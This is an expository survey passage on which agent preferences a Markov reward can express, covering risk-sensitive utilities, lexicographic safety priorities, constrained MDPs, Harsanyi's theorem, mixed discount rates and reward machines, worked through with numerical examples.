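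The median fails the first test. An agent that maximises the median return prefers a sure 1 to a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Now suppose the agent faces this choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise gets 10. Planning to take the sure 1 gives a median of 1. Planning to gamble gives 10 with probability 0.64, so the median is 10 and the agent now prefers the gamble. The goal of reaching a return of 3 passes the first test but fails the second.

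Marthe and colleagues prove that the only continuous summaries that work are exponential utilities, with the mean as a limiting case, and anything that ranks distributions in the same way. Independence and continuity reduce the problem to expected utilities E[f(R)]. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 and h. By the translation property, adding x to every return preserves the indifference, so

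½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

for every x. Differentiating with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating a second time gives ¼f″(x) = φ″(0)f′(x). So f″ is a constant multiple of f′, and f is linear if the constant is zero and exponential if it isn't.

The translation property is memorylessness restricted to functions of a return. One direction of independence is enough here because past and future rewards enter a sum in the same way. Some other affine-reward utilities also allow an agent to work backwards, but they are not functions of a return. One example is the utility of the traveller whose motorway had a multiplier of 5. She prefers the scenic road on its own but the motorway when a hotel follows, and no increasing function of a sum can reproduce that reversal.

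Carrying the full distribution therefore doesn't let the method optimise any more goals exactly, though Marthe and colleagues note other benefits, such as more stable learning. Evaluating a fixed policy is also easier than finding the best one. For example, dynamic programming can compute the variance of a policy's return exactly, but it can't be relied on to find the policy with the lowest variance. The theorem no longer applies if the agent includes its accumulated return in the state, but this takes much more computation.

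### Can a better reward function produce risk aversion?

Standard algorithms maximise a discounted sum and cannot use multipliers that vary with the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that choosing different rewards cannot make such an algorithm behave the same way. If two Markov rewards share a discount factor γ of at least 0.5 and put all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. An increasing function f of the return R preserves the order of sequences, so f(R) can be the return of a Markov reward only if the graph of f is a straight line. This excludes the standard risk-averse utilities, which are exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic functions.

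For curved functions, the exchange test gives a much shorter proof. Suppose that each of the first two steps can have a reward of 0 or 1 and that every later step has a reward of 0. The possible returns are 0, γ, 1 and 1 + γ. If f(R) were also a discounted sum of Markov rewards, it would have to satisfy

f(0) + f(1 + γ) = f(1) + f(γ).

The returns on each side have the same total, but those on the left are further apart, so the left side is smaller if f is strictly concave. This holds for any positive γ.

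Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem needs the condition γ ≥ 0.5, but it does need some lower limit on γ. With γ = 0.1, the first step at which two sequences differ can outweigh everything that follows. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three actions then rank sequences in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 3, but neither return is a multiple of the other plus a constant.

The theorem covers all sequences, even those that can't occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate point out an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way. The state then determines the whole past, so a designer can choose rewards that add up to any function of the original return. But the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to do this, and the same rewards would lead to different behaviour in another one.

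### Exponential utility of a discounted return

Exponential utility loses its main advantage when the return is discounted. With a discount factor γ, a step with reward r followed by a future with return R′ has utility 1 − 2^(−(r + γR′)). Utility depends on the future through 2^(−γR′) instead of 2^(−R′), so from the start of the trajectory the agent ranks futures as if its risk aversion were γ times as large.

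Suppose that γ = 1/2 and the agent can either take a reward of 1.2 for certain or toss a coin for 4 or nothing. If the choice is immediate, the sure reward has utility 1 − 2^(−1.2) ≈ 0.57 and the coin toss has an expected utility of about 0.47, so the agent takes the sure reward. If two steps with no reward come first, discounting reduces the sure reward to 0.3 and the prize to 1. The expected utilities become about 0.19 and 0.25, so the agent prefers the coin toss. Adding the same two steps before both options reverses the ranking, so the preferences aren't memoryless.

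*A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* showed that optimal policies for an agent with exponential utility need not be stationary when the process never ends. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, observe that existing methods usually turn the problem into a risk-neutral one with a continuous state, which they must then approximate.

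*Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) gives a numerical example. Every second step, an agent enters a lottery with a prize of 7 and chooses one of three sets of terms. The discount factor is 0.95, and the agent's initial risk aversion is 1. The last two columns show how much each choice adds to the certainty equivalent of the whole sequence.

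| Terms | Chance of winning | First lottery | Fifth lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Pay nothing | 50% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Receive 1 | 20% | 1.22 | 0.88 |

The best plan is to take the sure payment in the first four lotteries and pay for the better odds from the fifth onwards. By then, eight steps have passed and the agent's effective risk aversion has fallen to 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. The plan has a certainty equivalent of 22.8, compared with 21.4 for always paying, the best policy that never changes.

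To follow this plan, the agent has to keep track of the time. If it reset its risk aversion to 1 at every lottery, it would always intend to switch later but would take the sure payment every time, which is worth only 15.6. A hyperbolic discounter who measures delays from the current step has the same problem.

Bäuerle and colleagues prove that a finite process always has an optimal policy that becomes stationary after a fixed number of steps. If the initial risk aversion is small enough, some optimal policy is stationary from the start. This policy also maximises the ordinary expected return and, among the policies that do so, has the smallest variance.

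Another remedy is to keep the risk aversion the same at every step, as Evan Porteus proposed in 1975. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max over a of r(s, a) + γ·C[V(s′)],

where C is the certainty equivalent for exponential utility with a fixed risk aversion. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, illustrate the effect with an agent that can either wait safely for nothing or earn 1 per step with a 1 per cent chance each time of falling into a state that costs 10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risk, which is worth 0.917, while waiting a step first is worth 0.826. Under Porteus's recursion, with a risk aversion of 0.1, taking the risk is worth −47.59 and waiting is worth 0.

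This recursion does not give the exponential utility of the discounted return, and the two can rank policies differently, as Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*. For tasks with nonnegative rewards that are certain to end under every stationary policy, they cite a result that the optimal values differ by at most K(1 − γ) on the exponential scale, where K bounds the expected number of steps. The recursion is therefore a good substitute when γ is close to 1 and tasks are short. In their experiments on a slippery grid beside a cliff, a risk-neutral learner took the short path along the edge, while highly risk-averse learners based on the recursion kept further away.

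### Separating risk from time

The two criteria differ because Porteus's recursion depends on when the agent learns the outcome of a gamble. Suppose γ = 1/2, risk aversion is ln 2 as before, and a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 4 or nothing two steps from now.

- If the toss takes place during the second step, its certainty equivalent at the end of that step is −log₂(½ + ½ × 2^(−4)) ≈ 0.91. Discounting this twice gives 0.23.
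- If the toss takes place during the first step, the agent then has a future worth 2 or nothing. The certainty equivalent is −log₂(½ + ½ × 2^(−2)) ≈ 0.68, and discounting it once gives 0.34.

The agent prefers the early toss even though the payments and their probabilities are the same and it can't act on the news. The expected utility of the return would be the same for both arrangements, whatever the utility function.

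David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a general theory of such preferences in 1978. They kept the VNM axioms for lotteries that resolve at a single date. But they dropped the convention that a lottery over later lotteries reduces to a single lottery. In their theory, utility satisfies

U = W(c, E[U′]),

where c is the current payoff, U′ is the utility from the next step on, and W increases in its second argument. If W is convex in that argument, the agent prefers to learn early, and if W is concave, it prefers to learn late. It is indifferent to timing only if W is a straight line in E[U′]. In that case U = r + m·E[U′], which is the affine-reward form again.

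Economists had another reason to want this extra freedom. In a discounted sum of utilities of consumption, the curvature of a single function determines both how much the agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. Someone who is very cautious about gambles must also be very keen to smooth her consumption, even when nothing is uncertain. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separated the two attitudes in 1989 with the recursion

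V = [(1 − β)c^(1−ρ) + βC^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ)), where C = (E[V′^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α)).

Here c is current consumption, β is the weight on the future, and C is the certainty equivalent of the future's value V′. The parameter ρ measures dislike of uneven consumption and α measures dislike of risk. (When either equals 1, a logarithmic version replaces the formula.)

Suppose that β = 1/2, ρ = 0 and α = 2. Then V = ½c + ½C, so under certainty the agent cares only about the discounted total of consumption, not how evenly it is spread. But the agent is still risk-averse, since an even chance of futures worth 1 and 3 has a certainty equivalent of 1/(½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = 1.5, below the average of 2. No discounted sum of utilities can combine these attitudes, because indifference to uneven consumption requires a linear utility function, which makes the agent risk-neutral.

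When α = ρ, the recursion gives the same ranking as a discounted sum of expected utilities. Otherwise the agent cares about when it learns what will happen, and prefers early news if α is greater than ρ. It will sometimes give up consumption for news it can't use. It can still plan by working backwards from the last step, and its later choices agree with its plans. But no Markov reward, even with multipliers, has an expected total that represents its preferences.

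## Several objectives: strict priorities, constraints and different discount rates

Bowling and colleagues imagine a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Its designer could give each objective its own reward, but would still need a rule for comparing a safer policy with a faster one. The most cautious rule ranks one policy above another only if it does at least as well on every objective. This leaves many pairs unranked, which violates completeness. Rules that rank every pair tend to violate another axiom. Strict priorities violate continuity, constraints violate independence, and adding up objectives with different discount rates violates dynamic consistency.

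### Strict priorities

Suppose the traveller has to cross an icy bridge to reach the good hotel, while the poor hotel is on the near side. She prefers to cross if doing so adds no risk of death, but prefers the poor hotel if it adds any risk, however small. This violates continuity, because no added risk p makes her indifferent between crossing and staying in the poor hotel.

A large penalty for death can't reproduce this preference. If the good hotel is worth 1, the poor one 0 and death −K, then crossing is worth (1 − p) − pK, which is positive whenever p is below 1/(1 + K). With K = 999, she would cross at any risk below one in a thousand. A designer who knows the environment can choose K to suit it. If the bridge is the only danger and the risk is always 1 per cent, any K above 99 keeps her off it. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that ordinary rewards may be enough when the environment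 is known and fixed. But if the same preferences have to hold in environments with risks of every size, no finite K is large enough.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility without continuity. If a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, each outcome has a vector of utilities instead of a single number. The agent averages these vectors and compares the results *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words. The first entry decides, the second matters only if the first entries are equal, and so on. For the traveller, death can have the utility (−1, 0), the poor hotel (0, 0) and the good hotel (0, 1). Crossing at a risk of 1 per cent is then worth

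0.01 × (−1, 0) + 0.99 × (0, 1) = (−0.01, 0.99),

which loses to (0, 0) on the first entry.

We can change these vectors in more ways than ordinary utilities without changing the ranking of lotteries. We can multiply each entry by a positive factor and add constants, and we can also add any multiple of the first entry to the second. This last change preserves the ranking because the second entry matters only between lotteries whose first entries are equal. Adding a multiple of the second entry to the first could change the ranking. In matrix terms, the permitted changes multiply the vector by a *lower-triangular* matrix, which has zeros above the diagonal, with positive diagonal entries, and then add a constant vector.

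Shakerinava and colleagues combine Hausner's theorem with memorylessness. The argument is the same as for single-number utilities, except that Hausner's uniqueness result replaces the one for VNM utilities. It gives

u(t·τ) = r(t) + M(t)u(τ),

where r(t) is now a vector of rewards and the multiplier M(t) is a lower-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, or the zero matrix if the step is terminal.

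The theorem also needs an assumption that its published statement omits. Hausner's result guarantees a finite number of entries only if there are finitely many outcomes, but the outcomes here are trajectories, and there are infinitely many of them. For example, an agent might give every step strict priority over all later ones, comparing expected rewards at the first step, then at the second if those are equal, and so on. Putting the same step in front of two futures never changes their order, so the agent is memoryless. But each step adds another level of priority, so no finite vector can represent the agent's preferences.

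### Safety first

One way to fix the number of entries at two is an axiom that Shakerinava and colleagues call *Safety First*. Let d be a disaster, and call a lottery safe if it has no chance of d. The axiom requires that

M ≻ pd + (1 − p)L

for all safe lotteries L and M and every probability p above 0. Even the worst safe lottery is better than the best one with a tiny chance of disaster added.

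If the agent also satisfies continuity among safe lotteries and isn't indifferent between all of them, the disaster can have utility (−1, 0) and each safe outcome (0, v), where v is an ordinary utility. The first entry for a lottery is then minus the probability of disaster. The second is the expected v given no disaster, multiplied by the probability of no disaster. Shakerinava and colleagues leave out that last factor when describing the second entry, but the ranking is the same because the second entry matters only between lotteries with the same probability of disaster.

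With memorylessness, a step that is neither disastrous nor terminal has the reward (0, r) and turns a future worth (u₁, u₂) into

(u₁, r + r·u₁ + m·u₂).

The term r·u₁ cancels the step's reward if a disaster follows. For example, suppose the scenic road has r = 2 and m = 1. If the traveller then reaches the good hotel, her trip is worth (0, 2 + 0 + 1) = (0, 3). If she dies on the bridge, it is worth (−1, 2 − 2 + 0) = (−1, 0), the same as dying after a drive on the motorway.

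From home, the scenic road followed by the bridge is worth (−0.01, 2.97), while the scenic road followed by the poor hotel is worth (0, 2), so she plans to stay in the poor hotel. If both hotels were across the bridge, the scenic road followed by the poor hotel would be worth (−0.01, 1.98). The first entries would then be equal, and she would choose the good hotel.

The same work's theorem about optimal policies doesn't cover this case, because it requires all diagonal entries to be below 1 and here the first equals 1. A deterministic, memoryless optimal policy still exists in a finite process where the agent discounts ordinary rewards by a constant factor below 1. To find it, the agent discards every action that raises the chance of disaster above the minimum. This leaves an ordinary discounted problem in which each reward counts in proportion to the chance of staying safe afterwards.

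Under strict priorities, a traveller who puts safety first will never take the scenic road if it is riskier than the motorway by even one in a billion, however good the view. Most decisions affect safety at least slightly, so the second objective would hardly ever matter. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that cases where objectives can't be traded off "may be less common in practice". A designer who wants the taxi to be safe enough, rather than as safe as possible, might set a limit on the risk instead.

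### Constraints

A constrained problem is to maximise the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within set limits. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári argues that this is often the easiest way to state what we want. A government may want to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy going, and a factory may want a robot that runs cheaply but still succeeds often enough. Neither has to decide in advance how much money an infection or failure is worth.

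Bowling and colleagues show which axioms constraints violate, using an agent that chooses L or R twice. The four possible histories have these total rewards:

| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent maximises the expected first reward, provided that the expected second reward is at least 0. It prefers any lottery that meets this condition to any that doesn't.

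Let A be an even chance of RL and RR, and let B be LL for certain. A has expected rewards of 0.5 and 0, so it meets the constraint. B has rewards of 1 and −1 and doesn't, so the agent prefers A. Mixing each lottery equally with RR gives expected rewards of 0.25 and 0.5 for A's mixture, and 0.5 and 0 for B's. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the agent prefers B's because its first reward is higher. This reversal violates independence. It happens because mixing in RR raises the second reward enough for B to meet the constraint, which A already met.

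Continuity fails as well. Besides A, take an even chance of LR and RR, with expected rewards of 0 and 0, and LR for certain, with 0 and −1. The agent ranks them in that order. Any mixture of A and LR with some chance of LR breaks the constraint, so it is worse than the middle lottery, while A on its own is better. There is therefore no break-even point. (Bowling and colleagues use RR in place of LR, but RR meets the constraint, so their printed example doesn't work.)

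Someone who wants constraints might willingly give up independence. In response, Bowling and colleagues propose a weaker axiom, *sequential consistency*, which they think is much harder to reject. Under this axiom, if one way of continuing after a history is better when that history is only possible, it must still be better once the history is certain. Independence implies this axiom, and constraints violate it.

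Suppose a coin toss comes first. On tails the agent gets RR, and on heads it can choose between LL and RR. Before the toss, planning LL on heads gives expected rewards of 0.5 and 0, while planning RR gives 0 and 1. Both plans meet the constraint, so the agent plans LL. But if the coin lands heads and the agent applies the constraint only to what can still happen, LL has a second reward of −1 and is no longer allowed, so the agent switches to RR. It could stick to its plan by continuing to count the tails branch, but its choice would then depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed tails.

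This objection is less convincing if the other branches really happen. A taxi company with a limit on its average emissions over thousands of trips can sensibly let one trip use the allowance that another leaves unused. Expected emissions per trip closely approximate that average. If there is only a single trip with a single coin toss, no other trip can provide the allowance.

Szepesvári gives an example where the best action depends on where the agent might have started. The agent maximizes a main reward while keeping the expected value of a second, constrained reward at 0 or above. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. There are two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, for no reward, or move right, which earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the constrained one. An agent on the right earns 1 under both.

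If the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, the best policy is to move right from there with probability 1/3. The constrained reward is then 3/4 × (−1/3) + 1/4 = 0 and the main reward is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.5. Always staying on the left earns only 0.25, and always moving breaks the constraint. If the agent was certain to start on the left, it should never move, and if that probability was at most 1/2, it should always move. In all these cases the agent is on the left and knows it. An expected-utility maximiser would never do strictly better by randomising, and its choice would not depend on the probability of having started somewhere else.

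Adding the constrained reward to the main one with a weight λ can't replace the constraint. Moving right would then earn 1 − λ and staying 0, so the agent would always move if λ were below 1 and never move if λ were above 1. At λ = 1, moving one third of the time is optimal, but so is every other policy, including those that break the constraint. Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays at random, but not every strategy is a good one to adopt.

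The same limitation affects a much wider class of goals. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) studied goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. They showed that a fixed reward for each state and action can't express every goal in this class, which includes constrained problems.

### Weighted sums and Harsanyi's theorem

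Adding up the rewards with fixed weights avoids all these difficulties if the objectives share a discount factor. Skalse and Abate, whose theorem on risk came up earlier, proved that nothing else does. They consider several Markov rewards R₁, …, Rₖ in a given environment, and a ranking of all policies that depends only on their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. If any single Markov reward produces this ranking, then so does

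w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

for some fixed weights.

The proof represents each policy by its discounted visits, which are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits weighted less. The expected return under any Markov reward is a linear function of these numbers. Suppose a single Markov reward R reproduces the ranking. Two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ must tie, so they have the same return under R. Starting from a policy that gives every action positive probability, we can change the visits slightly in any direction the environment allows. If such a change leaves every Jᵢ the same, it also leaves the return under R the same. Because all these returns are linear in the visits, the return under R must be a weighted sum of the Jᵢ plus a constant.

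The theorem excludes strict priorities and constraints, except where only one of the objectives makes a difference. It also excludes ranking policies by their lowest expected return on any objective. Suppose one policy has expected returns of 4 and 0 on two objectives, and another has 0 and 4. Each scores 0 by this rule, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives expected returns of 2 and 2, which scores 2. With a weighted sum, the coin toss would score the average of the two policies' scores, so it couldn't beat both.

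The agent's preferences depend on whether it takes averages before or after combining the objectives. The rule above averages first, which is why it violates independence. An agent could instead find the smaller total on each trajectory and then average, which would give the coin toss a score of 0. That agent satisfies the VNM axioms, since it has a utility for each trajectory, but its utility usually isn't a sum of Markov rewards.

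Skalse and Abate compare their result with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about groups of people. Harsanyi assumed that each member's ranking of lotteries and the group's ranking all satisfy the VNM axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. To see why, describe each lottery by the list of its expected utilities for the members. Because of the indifference condition, the group's utility depends only on this list. Mixing two lotteries averages both their lists and their utilities for the group, so the group's utility is a linear function of the list. If the group also never goes against a preference that all its members share, the weights can be nonnegative.

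Skalse and Abate's version replaces people with objectives. Their theorem doesn't follow from Harsanyi's, because Harsanyi's assumes finitely many outcomes and requires a ranking of every lottery over them. A process can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

### Should trade-offs be linear?

Someone who thinks a single reward is enough can use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that nonlinear rules are mistakes rather than goals that rewards fail to capture. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Richard Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They object that the best compromise between two objectives may be a policy that we can't find by maximizing a weighted sum of the two, whatever the weights.

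For example, suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With weights w and 1 − w, the third policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so a designer who wants the third policy can't get it by adjusting w. Defenders of weighted sums will answer that tossing a coin between the first two policies gives expected returns of (5, 5), which is better than the third policy on both objectives.

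Whether this answer succeeds depends on what the numbers measure. If they are the VNM utilities of two people who share a robot, both people would prefer the coin toss to the balanced policy, and a designer who chose the balanced policy would be overruling both of them. The designer might have a reason to do so, such as wanting neither person to end up with nothing, but that reason could not come from the two people's preferences over lotteries.

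If the numbers measure minutes and energy saved, however, the argument does not apply. A passenger may think that the tenth minute saved matters less than the first, so the expected number of minutes is not her expected utility. She can prefer the certain (4, 4) without breaking any of Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi's theorem supports linear trade-offs between utilities, but designers usually start with such measurements.

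Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons to keep the objectives separate even when a weighted sum is correct. An agent that has learned about each objective can adapt immediately if people's priorities change, and can explain a choice in terms of how many seconds it added and how much it reduced the chance of a collision. These are good reasons to store several rewards, but they don't affect what a single reward can express.

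### Objectives with different discount rates

The results on weighted sums assumed a shared discount factor. Pitis's 2023 paper on combining objectives shows what happens when the objectives' discount factors differ, using the example of a person who can either work or play each day. Play has a reward of 0.5 a day and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 a day and a discount factor of 0.9. The person values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

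| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But if the person does the same calculation tomorrow, starting work at once is again worth 3.00 and playing for one more day 3.20. The person therefore plays every day, always intending to start work the next morning, and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

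Today the person prefers to work tomorrow, by 3.20 to 3.18, but when tomorrow comes they prefer to play, by 3.20 to 3.00. This violates dynamic consistency. Each objective is dynamically consistent on its own, because each is an ordinary discounted sum, so the inconsistency comes entirely from adding them. As with hyperbolic discounting, the person can avoid it by measuring all delays from the first day, but this gives up memorylessness.

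Pitis proves that no other way of combining such objectives would do better. The main conditions on the combined ranking of prospects are:

- it satisfies the VNM axioms;
- it is dynamically consistent;
- it satisfies Markov preference, so it doesn't depend on the time or the history;
- it respects unanimity, so that, among other things, it is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is.

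The separate objectives also satisfy the first three conditions. If two of them have different discount factors and neither is ignored, these conditions are in general incompatible.

The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem. The VNM axioms and unanimity imply that the combined utility is a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, and Markov preference implies that the weights stay the same from one day to the next. We can then choose two policies for tomorrow, Π and Ω, such that Π is better on the first objective, Ω is better on the second, and the two weighted differences have the same size D. The combined agent will be indifferent between them tomorrow. Today, discounting shrinks the first difference to γ₁D and the second to γ₂D. The combined utilities of Π and Ω therefore differ by (γ₁ − γ₂)D, which isn't zero, so the agent strictly prefers one of the policies today but will be indifferent tomorrow.

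The argument holds however the combined agent discounts. Letting its discount factor vary with the state and action therefore doesn't help here, though it solved the problem of the walk along the cliff.

One of the conditions must be dropped. The agent may put off work forever if it lacks dynamic consistency, or override a judgement that all its objectives share if it lacks unanimity. Pitis gives up Markov preference and shows that the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, which is the objective's current weight. After every step, the agent multiplies this weight by the objective's own discount factor and divides it by the discount factor for the combined reward.

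In the example, let the combined discount factor be 0.9. The weight on work stays at 1, while the weight on play is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, while a day of work is always worth 0.3. The agent plays on the first day and works from then on, for a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20, and it never has a reason to change this plan.

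After ten days, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.3 per cent of its original value. In the long run, the agent's choices depend almost entirely on the most patient objective. This may be acceptable for one person's work and play, but it is harder to accept if the objectives belong to different people, because an impatient person would soon have almost no influence over an agent that is supposed to serve everyone. Someone who joins later also needs a starting weight, which the update rule doesn't supply.

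## Which failures a richer state description repairs

As we saw at the start, any VNM utility over trajectories is a sum of rewards if the reward for a step t may depend on the whole history h before it:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

The sum *telescopes*, meaning its intermediate terms cancel. The per-step rewards become Markov if we redefine the state as the entire history. The preferences then satisfy even path-obliviousness, with the potential φ(h) = u(h), but only because the axiom no longer restricts anything. Additivity and path-obliviousness restrict what an agent may prefer after different pasts that lead to the same state, and when the state is the history, no two pasts from the starting point do. Whether a ranking is additive therefore depends on what the state contains.

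The construction starts from a utility u, so it can't repair preferences that violate the VNM axioms. Constraints on expected totals violate independence, and strict priorities violate continuity, however much history the state includes. Adding history doesn't help with Epstein and Zin's recursive preferences either. They have no Markov reward, but Haskell lists them among the preferences that need no memory of the past, so the state already contains all the relevant history.

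### Splitting the town

The traveller with utilities 2, 3, 1 and 0 wants one treat per trip, so her choice of hotel depends on the road she took. Suppose we replace the state "town" with two states, one for arriving by the scenic road and one for arriving by the motorway. The following rewards then add up to her utilities:

| Road | Reward for the road | Good hotel | Poor hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
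| Scenic | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Motorway | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same split makes the traveller's utilities of 5, 2, 1 and 0 additive. Her hotels are worth 3 and 0 after the scenic road and 1 and 0 after the motorway, so the rewards no longer need multipliers.

The split increases the number of rewards from four to six. In the earlier example with two options at each of twenty stages, a plain sum needed 40 rewards. The sum needs 78 if the state also records the previous choice, and 2,097,150 if the state records every previous choice, which is about twice the number of complete trajectories. Learning also becomes slower, because an agent that has tried the good hotel after the motorway has learned nothing about its reward after the scenic road. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning.

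The agent also has to observe the new part of the state. If the designer's software records the road but the traveller in town can't see the record, she will get different rewards at the same hotel without being able to tell why. If roadworks determine the road at random, she can average only 1.5, instead of the 2 she would get by remembering the road.

### How much of the past to keep

For a plain sum, two pasts h and h′ that end in the same place can share a state exactly when every continuation τ adds the same amount to both:

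u(h·τ) − u(h) = u(h′·τ) − u(h′).

If this holds for h and h′, it also holds when both are extended by the same step t, since both sides change by equal amounts. The agent can therefore work out its new state from its old state and the latest step. Grouping pasts this way gives the smallest state that makes u additive.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* uses a looser rule, which merges two histories into one state if they end in the same environment state and the agent ranks all policies from there the same way after either one. This makes preferences independent of the past, but not necessarily additive. The 5, 2, 1, 0 traveller prefers the same hotel after either road, so the looser rule treats the town as one state, while a plain sum of rewards requires two.

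A memoryless agent's ranking differs from a plain sum of rewards by a multiplier. A step t after a past τ adds m(τ)r(t) to the total, where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers so far. Including m(τ) in the state makes any memoryless ranking additive. For a discounted sum, adding a clock is enough. The agent can still choose well without m(τ), because it scales all possible futures equally.

Pitis warns that the new set of states may be uncountable even if the original set is finite. That requires uncountably many actions, since finitely many states and actions produce only countably many finite histories. Even a countably infinite set of states is too large for a table.

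Haskell solves a more general version of the problem, for a fixed number of periods and preferences that need not have an expected utility. Two histories share a state if they meet three conditions:

- they end in the same physical state;
- every plan for the future is equally good after both;
- they still share a state after any further step that is the same for both.

The third condition makes it possible to update the state at each step. Without it, two histories could share a state today but need separate states tomorrow, and the agent would not know which of the two it had reached. Haskell proves that no coarser summary supports the same step-by-step evaluation of plans. The agent can find its best plan by working backwards over the reduced states, provided its options also depend only on the reduced state. If a past purchase affects what the agent can afford but not what it wants, the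 state must still record the purchase.

In one of Haskell's examples, the agent's attitude to uncertainty depends on its confidence y, a number between 0 and 1. After each period, y becomes αs + (1 − α)y, where s is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The agent needs to remember only y, but y can hold a lot of information. With α = ½, each new outcome becomes the first binary digit of y and moves the earlier digits along, so y encodes the entire sequence of outcomes. Remembering y is useful because old outcomes soon have little effect on it. An agent that rounds y to three decimal places forgets the distant past but behaves almost as before.

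### Finite machines

A *reward machine* gives the reward a limited memory in the form of finitely many internal states. Skalse and Abate credit the idea to Rodrigo Toro Icarte and others. The machine reads each transition, issues a reward that depends on the transition and its current internal state, and then moves to its next internal state. The rewards are Markov if the agent's state includes the machine's internal state.

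| Preference | What the machine remembers | Internal states |
|---|---|---|
| See both parts of the film | Whether the viewer saw part one | 2 |
| Keep moving in the same direction on a grid | The first direction, if any | 5 |
| Give each of ten children one doughnut | Which children have had one | 1,024 |
| Spend equal numbers of days at the museum and the beach, on a trip of any length | The difference between the two numbers | Infinitely many |

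When the number of steps is fixed and there are finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many histories, so a finite machine is always enough. The number of internal states may still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The preference in the last row can require infinitely many internal states when there is no limit on the number of steps. Suppose a trip is worth 1 if it has as many museum days as beach days and 0 otherwise. If the tourist has had k more museum days than beach days, another k beach days make the trip worth 1, but the same k days don't do so after any other surplus. Each surplus therefore needs its own state. If the tourist objects only when the difference first exceeds three, eight states are enough, one for each difference from −3 to 3 and one for having exceeded the limit.

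Some failures remain however much memory a reward machine has. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves that reward machines can't reproduce some orderings of policies that can be expressed in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal". Suppose an agent moves to the goal with probability ε at each step and otherwise waits. Every policy with ε above 0 is certain to reach the goal eventually, so these policies are all equally good, while the policy with ε = 0 is worse because it never does. With finitely many possible rewards and a fixed discount factor below 1, the expected return changes continuously with ε, so if it is the same for every positive ε, it must also be the same at 0. Removing the discount repairs this failure, since an undiscounted reward of 1 for first reaching the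 goal ranks the policies correctly.

### A running total

When an agent cares about some function of its return, the relevant part of the past is often a single number. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a quantity they call *stock* to the state. Bäuerle and Ott had introduced it in 2011 for a measure of risk, and Kreps outlined an undiscounted version in 1977. If the stock is c and the next reward is r, the new stock is

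c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the total at the current value of rewards. Suppose the traveller wants a return of 3, so her stock starts at −3. Without discounting, the scenic road brings it to −1, so she takes a sure reward of 1 in town. The motorway leaves it at −3, so she tosses a coin for 3 or nothing. With γ = 1/2, the scenic road brings her stock to (−3 + 2)/½ = −2. She now needs a reward of 2 in town, because rewards there are discounted by half.

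Without discounting, the telescoping construction now needs only the stock. If the agent's utility is f(c₀ + R), where c₀ is the initial stock and R is the return, a step that changes the stock from c to c′ gets the reward f(c′) − f(c). These rewards add up to f(c₀ + R) − f(c₀). With twenty steps and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 21 possible totals, compared with more than a million histories.

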